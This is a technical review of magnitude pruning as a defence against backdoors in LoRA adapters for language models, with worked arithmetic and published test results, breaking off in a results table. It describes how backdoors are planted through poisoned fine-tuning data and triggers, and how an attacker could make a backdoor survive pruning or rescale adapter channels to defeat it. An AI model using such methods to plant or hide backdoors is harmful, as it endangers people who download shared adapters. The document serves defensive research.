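# Magnitude pruning as a defence against backdoors in fine-tuned models

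## Backdoors, adapters and how magnitude pruning works

Magnitude pruning sets a neural network's smallest weights (the learned numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs) to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Engineers developed it to save memory and computation. Security researchers later adopted it for removing backdoors from language models, largely because it requires only the weights, without training data or any knowledge of what the backdoor is. Papers that propose a new defence often include it, or something with a similar name, as a simple baseline for comparison.

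### What a backdoor is and how researchers measure one

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained into a model to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, which may be a word, a phrase, a writing style or a sentence pattern. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, built a typical one. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 200 poisoned examples. Each poisoned example paired a harmful request containing the nonsense string "gaojgajsgdiajitutapweiugmal" with an answer that complied. They also included refusals of harmful requests so that the model would still normally refuse them. On 99 harmful test requests, the fine-tuned model failed to refuse 5.05% of the time without the string and 83.84% of the time with it.

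The second number is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the backdoor behaviour. It depends heavily on how researchers score the responses. Iwahana and colleagues search each response for refusal phrases and score a success whenever they find none, so a garbled non-answer would also count. The choice of test triggers matters at least as much. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) poisoned a small model and measured an ASR of 100.0% with the exact trigger from training, but 60.4% on the same model when they averaged over 20 assorted suffixes.

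A defence has to lower the ASR without wrecking the model, so papers also report utility, meaning how well the model does ordinary tasks on inputs without the trigger. Iwahana and colleagues measure it with MT-Bench, a set of general questions on which another model, GPT-4o, grades the helpfulness of each answer from 0 to 10. Their backdoored Llama scored 5.30. One of the defences they compared, BEEAR, searches for a disturbance inside the network that imitates a backdoor and trains the model to answer safely despite it. BEEAR cut the ASR on the nonsense-string backdoor to 8.08%, the second-best result in the comparison, but it also left the model with a utility score of 1.59. That is too low for the model to be useful, and the ASR alone doesn't show the damage. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports the same trade-off in smaller text classifiers, where several existing defences sometimes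 lowered the ASR, but inconsistently and often with a loss of accuracy on clean inputs.

How much utility a model keeps after pruning also depends on the task, so a general test alone can miss serious damage. In one case in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), pruning a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cut its score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 49.39% to 2.32%, while its score on general instructions fell only from 73.00% to 69.05%.

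### LoRA adapters

Many of the backdoored models in recent experiments were fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small addition to them. Plain fine-tuning changes every weight, which takes a lot of computation, and each new version needs as much storage as the original model. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reported 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

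Take one weight matrix W₀, with d_out rows and d_in columns. LoRA leaves W₀ as it is and learns two thin matrices: B, with d_out rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and d_in columns. The number r is the rank, and it is small, often 8. For an input x, the layer now computes

h = W₀x + ΔWx, where ΔW = (α/r)BA.

ΔW, the update, is the change that fine-tuning makes to the matrix, and α is a constant the trainer picks beforehand. Fu and Gao used r = 8 and α = 16, which doubles the product BA. *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024) used r = 8 and α = 32, which quadruples BA.

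The adapter can be viewed as r separate rank channels, each made up of one column of B and the matching row of A. The row of A computes a weighted sum of the input, and the column of B sets the direction in which that sum shifts the layer's output. A rank-8 adapter has eight such channels in each matrix it modifies, and everything it does there, useful or malicious, goes through them.

Training usually starts with small random numbers in A and zeros in B, so that the adapter contributes nothing at the first step (*BaLoRA*, 2026). After training, the user can keep the adapter as a separate file or merge it into the base model by adding the update to the base weights, W₀ + ΔW. The merged model runs at the same speed as the original.

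Fu and Gao focus mostly on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba. One of the matrices in each of its feed-forward blocks turns 896 numbers into 4,864, so it holds 4,864 × 896 = 4,358,144 weights. A rank-8 adapter for that matrix holds 8 × (4,864 + 896) = 46,080, or about 1.1% as many. Fu and Gao attach adapters to 168 matrices, seven in each of 24 layers. Together, the adapters hold roughly 4.4 million weights, under 1% of the number in the model.

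LoRA adapters are small enough to share easily. *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the size of an adapter as about 10 MB, compared with 14 GB for the full Llama-2-7B model it modifies. People train an adapter for some skill and post it on a public hub such as Hugging Face, where others download it and add it to their own copy of the base model, sometimes alongside several other adapters. An adapter can do its advertised job well and still carry a backdoor. Liu and colleagues took a LoRA that helps with programming and fine-tuned it further so that it would mention Amazon when asked about OpenAI. Poisoned data amounting to just 1 to 2% of the original training set raised the share of such answers from 0 to 85%, while the score on a standard programming benchmark barely changed (0.198 before and 0.194 after, against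 0.174 for the base model with no adapter).

A user who tests the download on programming problems will therefore notice nothing wrong. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user in this position, who trusts the base model but not the adapter, and has neither the trigger nor any poisoned examples. Throwing the adapter away would remove the backdoor, but also the skill the user downloaded it for. A rule that could clean the file without the trigger or poisoned examples is therefore appealing.

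### The pruning rule

Magnitude pruning is short enough to write out in full.

1. Choose a group of weights to compare with one another, and a sparsity s, the share of them to remove.
2. Take the absolute value of every weight in the group and sort.
3. Find the threshold τ at or below which the share s of the values lies.
4. Set every weight with an absolute value at or below τ to zero, and keep the others exactly as they were.

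No step involves running the model on anything. The sign of a weight plays no part, so −0.60 outranks 0.50.

The choice of group in step 1 affects which weights are pruned. Suppose a network has two small layers, P and Q, with three weights each, and every weight in Q is smaller in magnitude than every weight in P. A sparsity of one third means pruning two of the six weights. Layer-wise ranking compares weights only within the same layer, so it prunes the smallest weight from each. Global ranking compares all six together, so it prunes two weights from Q and none from P.

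| Layer | Weight | Absolute value | After layer-wise pruning | After global pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| P | −0.60 | 0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| P | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0** | 0.50 |
| Q | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Q | −0.10 | 0.10 | −0.10 | **0** |
| Q | 0.04 | 0.04 | **0** | **0** |

Layer-wise pruning deletes a weight of 0.50 and keeps one of 0.10 because it removes the same fraction of weights from each layer. Global pruning never deletes a larger weight while keeping a smaller one, but it has a worse flaw. At a sparsity of one half, it removes layer Q entirely. *Pruning as a Domain-specific LLM Extractor* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes layer-wise comparison as the standard practice for magnitude pruning on language models.

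Zhang and colleagues also make the usual distinction between unstructured pruning, which removes individual weights and leaves zeros scattered through a matrix, and structured pruning, which removes whole components. In a language model, the components might be neurons, attention heads (parallel units that let the model relate one word to another) or entire layers. Ranking components by magnitude requires a single number for each, such as the norm of all its weights, so one large weight can keep a neuron from being pruned even if its other weights are tiny. In an adapter, the natural component is the rank channel. "Magnitude pruning" without qualification nearly always means the unstructured kind.

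Pruning an adapter also requires choosing which numbers to rank. The most direct option is to prune the entries of B and A as they are stored. In the Qwen matrix above, a zero in B cuts one channel off from one output and changes up to 896 entries of the update, while a zero in A cuts one input off from one channel and changes up to 4,864. The entries of A also partly reflect their random starting values, so their size is not purely a result of training. A second option is to multiply out ΔW and prune its entries. Each zero then changes only one entry of the update, but the result will usually no longer fit into two thin matrices. A third option is to merge first and prune W₀ + ΔW, where each number is the sum of an old weight and a change to it, and a zero deletes both. The factor α/r does not affect the ranking within a single update, since it scales every entry equally, but it matters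 in a merged model because it sets how large the changes are relative to the weights they modify.

Sparsity figures are also ambiguous unless a paper specifies whether they refer to the adapter or the merged model. Iwahana and colleagues prune 50% of the parameters in their adapter, which they note is about 0.15% of the parameters in the whole model. Pruning 50% of a merged model removes far more parameters, so the two 50% figures are not comparable.

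### From compression to defence

Pruning by weight size became popular as a form of compression. Han and colleagues, in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015), trained a network normally, removed every connection whose weight fell below a threshold, and then retrained the remaining connections. They reported that accuracy suffers significantly without the retraining. A data-free defence has to skip that step, because the person pruning a suspect adapter has no data to retrain on, so some loss of utility is to be expected for that reason alone.

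Why should small weights be the ones to go? Zhang and colleagues set out the standard reasoning, which measures the importance of a weight w by how much the model's loss (its average error on some dataset) changes when w becomes zero. To second order the change is

|g·w + ½H·w²|,

where g is the slope of the loss with respect to w and H is its curvature. At the end of successful training the slope is near zero, which leaves ½H·w². If H were the same for every weight, ranking by importance and ranking by absolute value would give the same order. Magnitude pruning in effect makes that assumption. It is a crude one, though Zhang and colleagues describe the method as a simple and robust baseline that has beaten many others. For compression it only has to be roughly right on average. But the loss in this argument is a loss on ordinary data, and a backdoor by design has next to no effect on ordinary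 data. So the argument gives a reason to expect that magnitude pruning will preserve normal behaviour, and no reason at all to expect that it will remove the abnormal kind.

The idea that pruning might remove a backdoor has a separate origin. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), which studied image and speech recognition, built on Gu and colleagues' observation that backdoored inputs activated neurons that stayed dormant on clean inputs. A network that learns a backdoor without losing accuracy on its normal task must have had spare capacity, and the backdoor could be using neurons that were otherwise idle. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in their own face and speech models.

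Liu and colleagues based their pruning defence on this premise. The defender runs clean validation inputs through the network, records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and removes neurons one at a time, least active first, until accuracy on clean inputs drops past a set limit. They describe three phases. The first neurons removed respond to neither clean inputs nor the trigger, so removing them changes nothing. The next neurons respond to the trigger but not to clean inputs, so the ASR falls while accuracy holds. Pruning then reaches neurons used for the normal task, and the defender stops. This lowered the ASR from 99% to 0% on face recognition, from 77% to 13% on speech recognition, and from 98% to 35% on traffic signs.

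Liu and colleagues then designed an attack to get around pruning. An attacker who knows about the defence trains a clean network, prunes its dormant neurons, trains what remains on poisoned data, and finally puts the pruned neurons back. The backdoor now shares its neurons with the normal task, and the defender starts by removing dormant neurons that the backdoor doesn't use. In the face recognition network, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer stayed dormant on both clean and triggered inputs. Pruning could no longer separate the two behaviours. On speech recognition, getting the ASR down to the same 13% now reduced accuracy by 55% instead of 4%. They concluded that clean and backdoored inputs need not activate different parts of a network. A backdoor could suppress neurons that clean inputs activate, or depend on how strongly a neuron fires rather than whether it fires.

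To address this, they followed the pruning with a short round of training on clean data, and called the method Fine-Pruning. Pruning removes neurons that stay dormant on clean data, which fine-tuning alone tends to leave unchanged because they receive no gradient from that data. If the attacker has put the backdoor in neurons that also fire on clean data, pruning misses it, but fine-tuning can still change those neurons. The experiments covered only convolutional networks with ReLU activations (which output exactly zero for any negative input), and Liu and colleagues said they could not be sure the defence carried over to other architectures.

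Even where the premise of idle neurons holds, a neuron's inactivity does not show that its weights are small. Suppose a neuron has two inputs with weights of 2 and −2, and the inputs are equal on all clean data. The neuron then computes 2a − 2a = 0 every time and looks dormant, but if a trigger raises the first input by 1, it outputs 2. Fine-Pruning would remove this neuron early on. Magnitude pruning would keep it because its weights are large, and might well delete a weight of 0.05 elsewhere that carries a strong signal on every ordinary input. The attack on the pruning defence also shows in practice that activity and weight size are independent. The attacker keeps the decoy neurons dormant by lowering their biases (the constants a neuron adds to its weighted sum) and leaves their weights as honest training would have set them. The original argument for pruning away a backdoor therefore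 does not apply to magnitude pruning, and if magnitude pruning works, it must be for another reason.

### Wanda, and what papers mean by "pruning"

Between ranking by size and ranking by activity there is a compromise that appears throughout the recent literature. Wanda, a compression method that Sun and colleagues published in 2023, scores each weight by its absolute value times the norm of the input it multiplies, with the norm taken over a sample of data:

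score = |w| × ‖x‖.

Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the norm of its input because a weight affects the output only through its product with the input. Layer Q has weights of 0.20, −0.10 and 0.04. If the norms of their inputs are 1, 3 and 10, the scores are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. Wanda therefore removes the weight of 0.20, the largest of the three, and keeps the 0.04 that magnitude pruning would have removed first. Like Fine-Pruning, Wanda is a form of data-guided pruning, which scores weights or neurons by activations, gradients or sensitivity measured on data. A defender's sample will normally be clean, and in a clean sample an input that is large only when the trigger is present will look small.

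The three rules can disagree completely about which weights to cut, and the labels in published tables do not reliably distinguish them. Iwahana and colleagues use magnitude pruning, since their appendix says they set the LoRA parameters with the smallest absolute values to zero. However, they head the column "Pruning" and cite Sun and colleagues for it, which would lead most readers to assume Wanda. Huo and colleagues use Wanda but head the column "Fine-Pruning". Fu and Gao also use "Fine-Pruning", for a procedure that removes the rank channels with the lowest activation. This is recognisably the pruning half of the 2018 method, applied to channels instead of neurons. *LoRAScan* (2026) names the rule in its label, "WANDA".

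So papers may use the same column heading for different methods, or different headings for the same method. To judge whether a result counts for or against magnitude pruning, the reader has to find out which scoring rule the researchers used, which set of weights they ranked, and whether any training followed. Of the four papers just named, only the one by Iwahana and colleagues reports a test of magnitude pruning in a column labelled as pruning. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* also reports the collapse on HumanEval under the heading "Pruning", which doesn't identify the scoring rule that caused it.

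## What calculation predicts: weight size and the trigger

A few lines of arithmetic predict a good deal about what magnitude pruning will do to a backdoor. The quantity to follow is how far the trigger shifts the adapter's contribution to a layer's output. Write z(x) for the layer's input on an ordinary prompt x, and z(x + t) for its input on the same prompt with the trigger t added. Leaving out the constant α/r, Fu and Gao define the shift as

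BA(z(x + t) − z(x)).

The adapter file contains B and A but not the change in the layer's input, which nobody can compute without running the model on a triggered prompt. Magnitude pruning uses only the weights, so it does not account for the input change, which also helps determine the shift.

### Four weights and two triggers

Take a single output y of an adapted layer, and suppose the update connects it to four inputs:

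y = 0.9x₁ + 0.6x₂ + 0.1x₃ − 0.1x₄.

At 50% sparsity, magnitude pruning deletes 0.1 and −0.1, which leaves y = 0.9x₁ + 0.6x₂.

Suppose a trigger raises x₂ by 5 and leaves the other inputs unchanged. It raises y by 0.6 × 5 = 3 both before and after pruning, so the backdoor survives. A different trigger raises x₃ by 30. It raises y by 0.1 × 30 = 3 before pruning but has no effect afterwards. The four weights and the mask (the pattern of which weights are removed and which stay) are the same in both cases, so a defender who has only the weights cannot tell which case applies.

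Many triggers will presumably fall between these extremes. If a trigger raises x₂ by 2.5 and x₃ by 15, pruning cuts its effect on y from 3 to 1.5. The ASR then depends on how large an effect it takes to switch the model's behaviour. If an effect of 1 is enough, the ASR stays the same, but if it takes 2, the ASR falls to zero. The weights don't show which of these will happen.

### How little the smaller half of an adapter holds

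For a real adapter, with tens of thousands of entries per matrix, the same kind of calculation needs an assumption about how the entries are distributed. A simple assumption is that all entries of A and B are independent draws from normal distributions with mean zero, though the spread may differ between the two matrices. We also assume that the defender prunes each matrix separately at sparsity s.

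The natural measure of what pruning removes is the squared norm, the sum of the squares of all the entries. Let τ be the pruning threshold in standard deviations, and φ the standard normal density. The entries below the threshold then hold a share

s − 2τφ(τ)

of the matrix's squared norm. At 50% sparsity, τ is 0.674 and φ(τ) is 0.318, so the share is 0.500 − 2 × 0.674 × 0.318 = 0.071. Half of the entries hold only about 7% of the squared norm, because the square of a small number is very small.

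The layer uses the product BA, so we compare BA with the pruned product B′A′. Each matrix keeps a share ρ = 0.929 of its squared norm. The inner product of B′A′ with BA (multiply matching entries and add up) is about ρ² times the squared norm of BA, since each factor contributes one ρ and the cross terms between different rank channels average out to zero. The norm of B′A′ is about ρ times the norm of BA. The cosine between the two products is therefore ρ²/ρ = ρ, or about 0.93. A cosine of 1 would mean that pruning had not changed the update's direction.

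| Sparsity | Threshold τ | Squared norm removed from each matrix | Cosine between pruned and original BA | Share of the original update that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.674 | 7% | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 70% | 1.036 | 22% | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 1.645 | 56% | 0.44 | 0.19 |

The last column is ρ². The pruned update equals ρ² (0.86, 0.61 or 0.19) times the original, plus a remainder that points in an unrelated direction. At 50% sparsity, a trigger therefore loses on average about 14% of its original effect on the layer's output. A firmly trained backdoor should easily survive that loss. The measured result for the nonsense-string backdoor is consistent with this. When Iwahana and colleagues zeroed half of the adapter's parameters, the ASR fell only from 83.84% to 74.75%.

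Pruning the adapter to 90% sparsity weakens it roughly as much as cutting α to a fifth and adding noise. This should hurt the backdoor and the skill the user downloaded the adapter for about equally, since the calculation is the same for both. Pruning the adapter leaves the base weights intact, so the worst outcome is a base model with no working adapter.

These figures assume that the entries are normally distributed. If they were uniformly distributed about zero, the smaller half would hold 12.5% of the squared norm instead of 7%. If a few entries were very large, the smaller half would hold less. It can never hold more than half of the squared norm, and it holds exactly half only when every entry has the same absolute value. For a rank-8 adapter at 50% sparsity, pruning the entries of ΔW directly removes slightly under 7% of the squared norm, because each entry is a sum of eight products,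 whose distribution has somewhat heavier tails than a normal distribution. The cosine is then a little above 0.96.

The assumption that A and B are pruned separately matters more. In each of Qwen2.5-0.5B's feed-forward blocks, the matrix that turns 4,864 numbers back into 896 has a rank-8 adapter with 7,168 entries in B and 38,912 in A. B starts training at zero, so its entries could all end up smaller than those of A. If so, a defender who ranks the entries of both matrices together will delete all of B, and with it the entire update, at any sparsity above 16%. Iwahana and colleagues describe their pruning in a way that fits either separate or joint ranking.

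Independence is the weakest of the assumptions, because training aligns the adapter's entries with the task and the trigger, and the adapter works through this alignment. The table describes the effect on a typical input, so it may not hold for a trigger.

### Pruning the merged model

Merging first changes the calculation, because the base weights are usually much larger than the changes fine-tuning makes to them. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning usually moves a weight by less than 0.002. Here is a made-up example with four weights and updates of about that size.

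| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base weight | 0.0400 | −0.0300 | 0.0100 | −0.0050 |
| Update | 0.0010 | −0.0005 | 0.0020 | −0.0015 |
| Merged weight | 0.0410 | −0.0305 | 0.0120 | −0.0065 |
| Update left after pruning ΔW at 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.0020 | −0.0015 |
| Update left after pruning the merged weights at 50% | 0.0010 | −0.0005 | 0 | 0 |

Pruning the update keeps the third and fourth changes, which are the two largest. Pruning the merged weights removes those two and keeps the first and second, because the merged weights rank in the same order as the base weights and the two largest changes were made to small base weights.

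If the base weights and the updates are independent and normally distributed, and the base weights have twenty times the standard deviation, then at 50% sparsity the base weight alone determines whether about 97% of the entries are pruned. For the rest, adding the update moves the entry across the pruning threshold. Pruning therefore removes updates almost at random with respect to their size, which eliminates 49.9% of the update's squared norm. A trigger loses about half of its effect on the layer's output, compared with 14% when the defender prunes the LoRA matrices B and A instead.

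On that count merged pruning looks like the better defence, but it also removes half of the base weights. Under the same assumption, these hold only 7% of the base matrix's squared norm, but that is about 28 times the squared norm of the whole update, because the base matrix has a much larger norm. Measured by the norm itself, pruning changes the base weights five times as much as fine-tuning did. If the base weights were only ten times as spread out as the updates, the change would still be 2.7 times as large as the one from fine-tuning.

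Experiments by Yu and colleagues show the two kinds of damage separately. When they randomly deleted half of the changes that fine-tuning for mathematics had made in WizardMath-7B and left the base weights alone, the model's internal representations kept an average cosine similarity of about 0.85 with the originals. When they instead deleted 10% of the merged weights at random, WizardLM-13B's score on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 67.20 to 8.56, and WizardMath-13B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 64.22 to 0.38.

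Random deletion of 10% of the weights removes 10% of the squared norm on average, not far from the 7% that magnitude pruning removes at 50% sparsity. The comparison is rough. Yu and colleagues write that magnitude pruning gave similar results, but the scores they give are for random deletion. At 10% sparsity, magnitude pruning should disturb the model far less, since the smallest tenth of normally distributed weights holds only about 0.05% of the squared norm. Only a test can show how much disturbance a given model can tolerate.

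The calculation therefore predicts that merged pruning lowers ASR and utility together. The trigger loses half of its push, and the model abilities it relies on also get worse. For example, a backdoor that makes a model write malicious code needs a model that can write code. If pruning destroys that ability, the ASR drops to zero even if pruning hasn't singled out the backdoor's weights. To distinguish backdoor removal from general damage, a researcher could delete weights at random until the same amount of squared norm is gone, then check whether the ASR falls as far.

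For jailbreak backdoors the ASR could even rise, since scoring by refusal phrases counts gibberish as a success.

### One adapter, many sets of weights

Pruning the stored entries of B and A has a further problem, which exists even before anyone mentions a trigger. The entries are not a unique description of what the adapter does. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, set out the algebra. For any invertible r × r matrix M,

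BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA),

so the pair BM⁻¹ and MA gives exactly the same update as B and A. M can reorder the rank channels, rotate them into one another, or rescale them.

Rescaling is the easiest to follow by hand. In a rank-2 adapter with two inputs and two outputs, we can multiply channel 1's column of B by 10 and divide its row of A by 10. We can then prune the original and rescaled adapters at 50%.

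| | Original | Original, pruned | Rescaled | Rescaled, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1, column of B | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.6 | 8, 6 | 8, 6 |
| Channel 1, row of A | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.09, 0.07 | 0, 0 |
| Channel 2, column of B | 0.3, 0.2 | 0, 0 | 0.3, 0.2 | 0, 0 |
| Channel 2, row of A | 0.5, 0.4 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.4 |

Before pruning, both versions give the same update, with rows (0.87, 0.68) and (0.64, 0.50), so no prompt could distinguish them. After pruning, the original version keeps all of channel 1 and loses channel 2. The rescaled version keeps only the column of B from channel 1 and the row of A from channel 2. Each is multiplied by zeros in the product, so the update is zero. The result is the same whether the defender ranks the weights in the two matrices separately or together.

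If channel 1 carried the trigger and channel 2 the useful skill, pruning the original version would remove the skill and leave the backdoor working. Pruning the rescaled version would remove both. There is no obvious reason for honest training to produce channels this lopsided, so the example is extreme. But whoever uploads the adapter can rescale it in a moment without retraining, and no test of behaviour would reveal the change.

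Pruning the entries of ΔW avoids the problem because ΔW is the same for every choice of M. Ranking whole channels by the product of their column and row norms solves part of the problem. In the example, that product is 1.14 for channel 1 and 0.23 for channel 2 in both versions, but it still changes if M rotates the channels into one another. Masiak and colleagues address the ambiguity during training with a variant of LoRA that uses only the most active channels for each token. In this variant, only reordering the channels or rescaling them all by the same factor leaves the update unchanged, and neither affects which entries of a matrix are smallest.

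### Scoring by loss instead of size

Magnitude pruning assumes that the curvature H is the same for every weight. Hassibi and Stork reject this assumption in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*. The obvious improvement is to measure H. Le Cun, Denker and Solla did this for small networks in *Optimal Brain Damage*, decades before language models, to get beyond the approximation that "magnitude equals saliency". Their saliency score is the same ½H·w² used to justify magnitude pruning, but with H measured separately for each weight.

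The score is also based on the assumption that deleting several weights together raises the error by the sum of the increases from deleting each one alone. When Le Cun and colleagues tried the method on a digit-recognition network with 2,578 free parameters, deleting weights by saliency raised the error significantly less than deleting them by size.

For a weight that connects input x to some output, H is the average, over the training examples, of x² times the curvature of the error with respect to that output. H is therefore high for weights on strong inputs and zero for weights on inputs that are always zero, however large those weights are.

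We can apply this to the four weights from the start of the section. We measure the error as half the squared difference between y and its target, so the curvature with respect to y is 1, and assume the inputs have the following mean squares on clean data.

| Weight | Mean squared input, clean data | ½H·w² | Magnitude pruning at 50% | Optimal Brain Damage at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.405 | keeps | keeps |
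| 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.0018 | keeps | deletes |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.500 | deletes | keeps |
| −0.1 | 4 | 0.020 | deletes | deletes |

The weight of 0.1 is the most important of the four on ordinary inputs, yet magnitude pruning deletes it. The weight of 0.6 has little effect on ordinary inputs because clean text almost never activates its input. If the trigger works through that input, Optimal Brain Damage removes the backdoor with almost no effect on ordinary inputs, while magnitude pruning leaves the backdoor in place. Wanda would make the same choices here, because the square of its score is proportional to ½H·w² when the curvature with respect to the output is constant.

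Saliency calculated from the loss on clean data can still miss a backdoor. If the trigger works through x₃ instead, the backdoor survives pruning, because clean text uses that input heavily and its weight has the highest saliency of the four. A low saliency also doesn't show that a weight is malicious. The −0.1 weight has a low score and may be harmless, and a large adapter may have thousands like it. The score estimates how much removing a weight would harm ordinary behaviour, so the defence works only if the backdoor depends on weights that ordinary behaviour barely needs.

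Adding up the saliencies of single weights can also overestimate the effect of deleting them together. The neuron described earlier has weights of 2 and −2, and its two inputs are equal on all clean data, so it stays silent until a trigger raises one of them. If the inputs have a mean square of 1, each weight has a saliency of ½ × 1 × 4 = 2, because deleting either alone would make the neuron fire on clean text. The estimated increase in loss from deleting both is therefore 4, although the true increase on clean data is 0. As a result, Optimal Brain Damage would keep the two weights that a defender wants to remove.

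Hassibi and Stork's method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, accounts for these interactions and adjusts the remaining weights after each deletion. In the silent neuron, it could delete the 2 and move the −2 to zero without changing clean behaviour. They report that interactions between weights were strong in every problem they studied. In one experiment, they trained a nine-weight network to compute "exclusive or" (whether exactly one of two inputs is on) and removed a single weight by each method. Magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage each removed a weight the network needed, and retraining did not repair the damage. Optimal Brain Surgeon removed a different weight and kept the error at zero.

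So a small weight can be indispensable even in a network of nine weights. The table of interactions can identify such weights, but it has one entry for every pair of weights, or about 19 trillion entries for the 4.4 million weights in Fu and Gao's adapters.

### Most of an update is expendable

In research on model merging, which combines several fine-tuned models into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, Yu and colleagues proposed a procedure called DARE ("drop and rescale"). It sets each change that fine-tuning made to zero with probability p and multiplies the remaining changes by 1/(1 − p). With p at 90%, the fine-tuned models performed about as well as before. WizardMath-70B still did well at 99%, although its 7B and 13B versions failed there. These results at first look encouraging for defenders.

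Nine-tenths of an update may be expendable, but the reason DARE works suggests that deleting it would not reliably remove a backdoor. A layer's output is a sum of many terms, each a weight times an input. Deleting a random 90% of the terms and multiplying the rest by ten leaves the expected sum unchanged, and with enough terms the actual sum stays close to it. This holds for every input, including triggered ones. If a trigger acts through n equal terms, its effect after DARE at 90% typically varies from the original by 3/√n, which is about 9% for a thousand terms and 95% for ten. DARE would therefore barely change a backdoor that uses a thousand entries, but its effect on one that uses only a handful would be unpredictable. This extrapolates from the reasoning of Yu and colleagues, who measured useful skills, not backdoors.

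Yu and colleagues also compared DARE with magnitude pruning of the changes. DARE did better in most cases, and its lead grew with the share of changes deleted. Magnitude pruning still worked fairly well at moderate levels. With 70% of the changes deleted, 7B models scored 46.70 on GSM8K. But when they combined magnitude pruning with DARE's rescaling, that score fell to 0.37. The normal-distribution calculation explains the drop. The largest 30% of the changes account for 78% of the squared norm, so multiplying them by 1/0.3 makes the update about 2.6 times as strong as the original. Magnitude pruning keeps so much of an update that it needs no rescaling, which is a disadvantage for a defender trying to remove a backdoor from that update.

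*A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) disputes part of the explanation for DARE. It argues that random deletion is sufficient but not necessary to preserve performance, and that only the deletion's effect on the product of each change and the gradient of the loss has to be random. If that is right, a mask could be harmless for ordinary text but destroy a backdoor, because the two have different gradients. However, ranking changes by size does not select for such a mask.

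The redundancy also has limits. Yu and colleagues measured a coding model's weight changes from an earlier ancestor, Llama-2-13b. These changes were much larger, often more than 0.01 per weight, and deleting only 10% of them with DARE reduced the model's HumanEval score from 63.41 to 0. They conclude that the method needs small changes, of up to about 0.002. An attacker who trains for longer or at a higher learning rate could produce an update outside that range. The calculations for the merged model would then shift too, because the update would have more influence on which weights survive.

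### When small weights carry the backdoor

Magnitude pruning should work when the backdoor depends on many small weights and the wanted skill on large ones. Suppose the skill uses one weight of 0.9, and the trigger raises a hundred other inputs by 1 each, through weights of 0.03. These small effects all add in the same direction, so the trigger's combined effect is 100 × 0.03 = 3, as large as in the first example. Those hundred weights hold just 10% of the total squared norm (0.09 out of 0.90), yet deleting them removes the backdoor completely and leaves the skill unchanged. An attacker therefore can't conclude from the table of norms that a backdoor will survive, because the 7% that pruning removes could, in principle, contain all of it.

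Training could plausibly leave the backdoor in small weights and the skill in large ones. A writing-style trigger changes many inputs a little, which suits a backdoor spread over small weights, and poisoned examples are often a tiny share of the training data. In an adapter, though, the skill and the backdoor have to share a few rank channels. By Fu and Gao's definition, whatever the trigger adds to a layer's output is a combination of the columns of B, and the skill uses the same columns. Because the two behaviours share these entries, they are harder to separate cleanly by weight size.

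Other researchers have made the opposite assumption. *Data-free backdoor removal based on channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng et al., 2022) introduced CLP, a defence that prunes channels whose weights could amplify their input unusually strongly. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) uses CLP as a baseline, pruning every channel whose norm is more than one standard deviation above the layer's average. Like magnitude pruning, CLP needs no data, but it removes large weights instead of small ones. Each method can succeed on backdoors that fit its assumption, but a defender without the trigger cannot check which assumption holds for a given adapter.

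An attacker can check whether a backdoor survives magnitude pruning, and can also train it to survive. If the attacker first prunes the adapter, then trains the backdoor only into the remaining entries and keeps them large, later magnitude pruning will leave the backdoor in place. *Fine-Pruning* describes an attack on the pruning defence that uses the same method with neurons.

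## Tests of magnitude pruning on backdoored language models

In the tests below, researchers poisoned some of the fine-tuning data in the usual way, pruned the model or its adapter, and counted how often the trigger still worked. None of them trained the backdoor to survive pruning.

### Pruning only the adapter

Iwahana and colleagues ran the test closest to the situation of someone who has downloaded a suspect adapter. They used LoRA to put each of three jailbreak backdoors into a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In each copy, they then zeroed the 50% of LoRA parameters with the smallest magnitudes.

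The nonsense string triggered one backdoor. Shakespearean style triggered another, and the researchers produced it by rewriting each request with a small GPT-2 model trained to paraphrase. The last backdoor responded to a sentence pattern, a question that opens with a word such as "how" or "why". The researchers used GPT-4o to rewrite the requests to fit this pattern.

Every ASR in this experiment is based on 99 harmful requests. The table converts the percentages back into counts and adds 95% intervals, which the original results lack.

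| Trigger | Successes before pruning | Successes after pruning | Change in ASR, in percentage points | Utility before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense string | 83 (75 to 90%) | 74 (65 to 82%) | −9.1 (−20.3 to +2.1) | 5.30, 5.49 |
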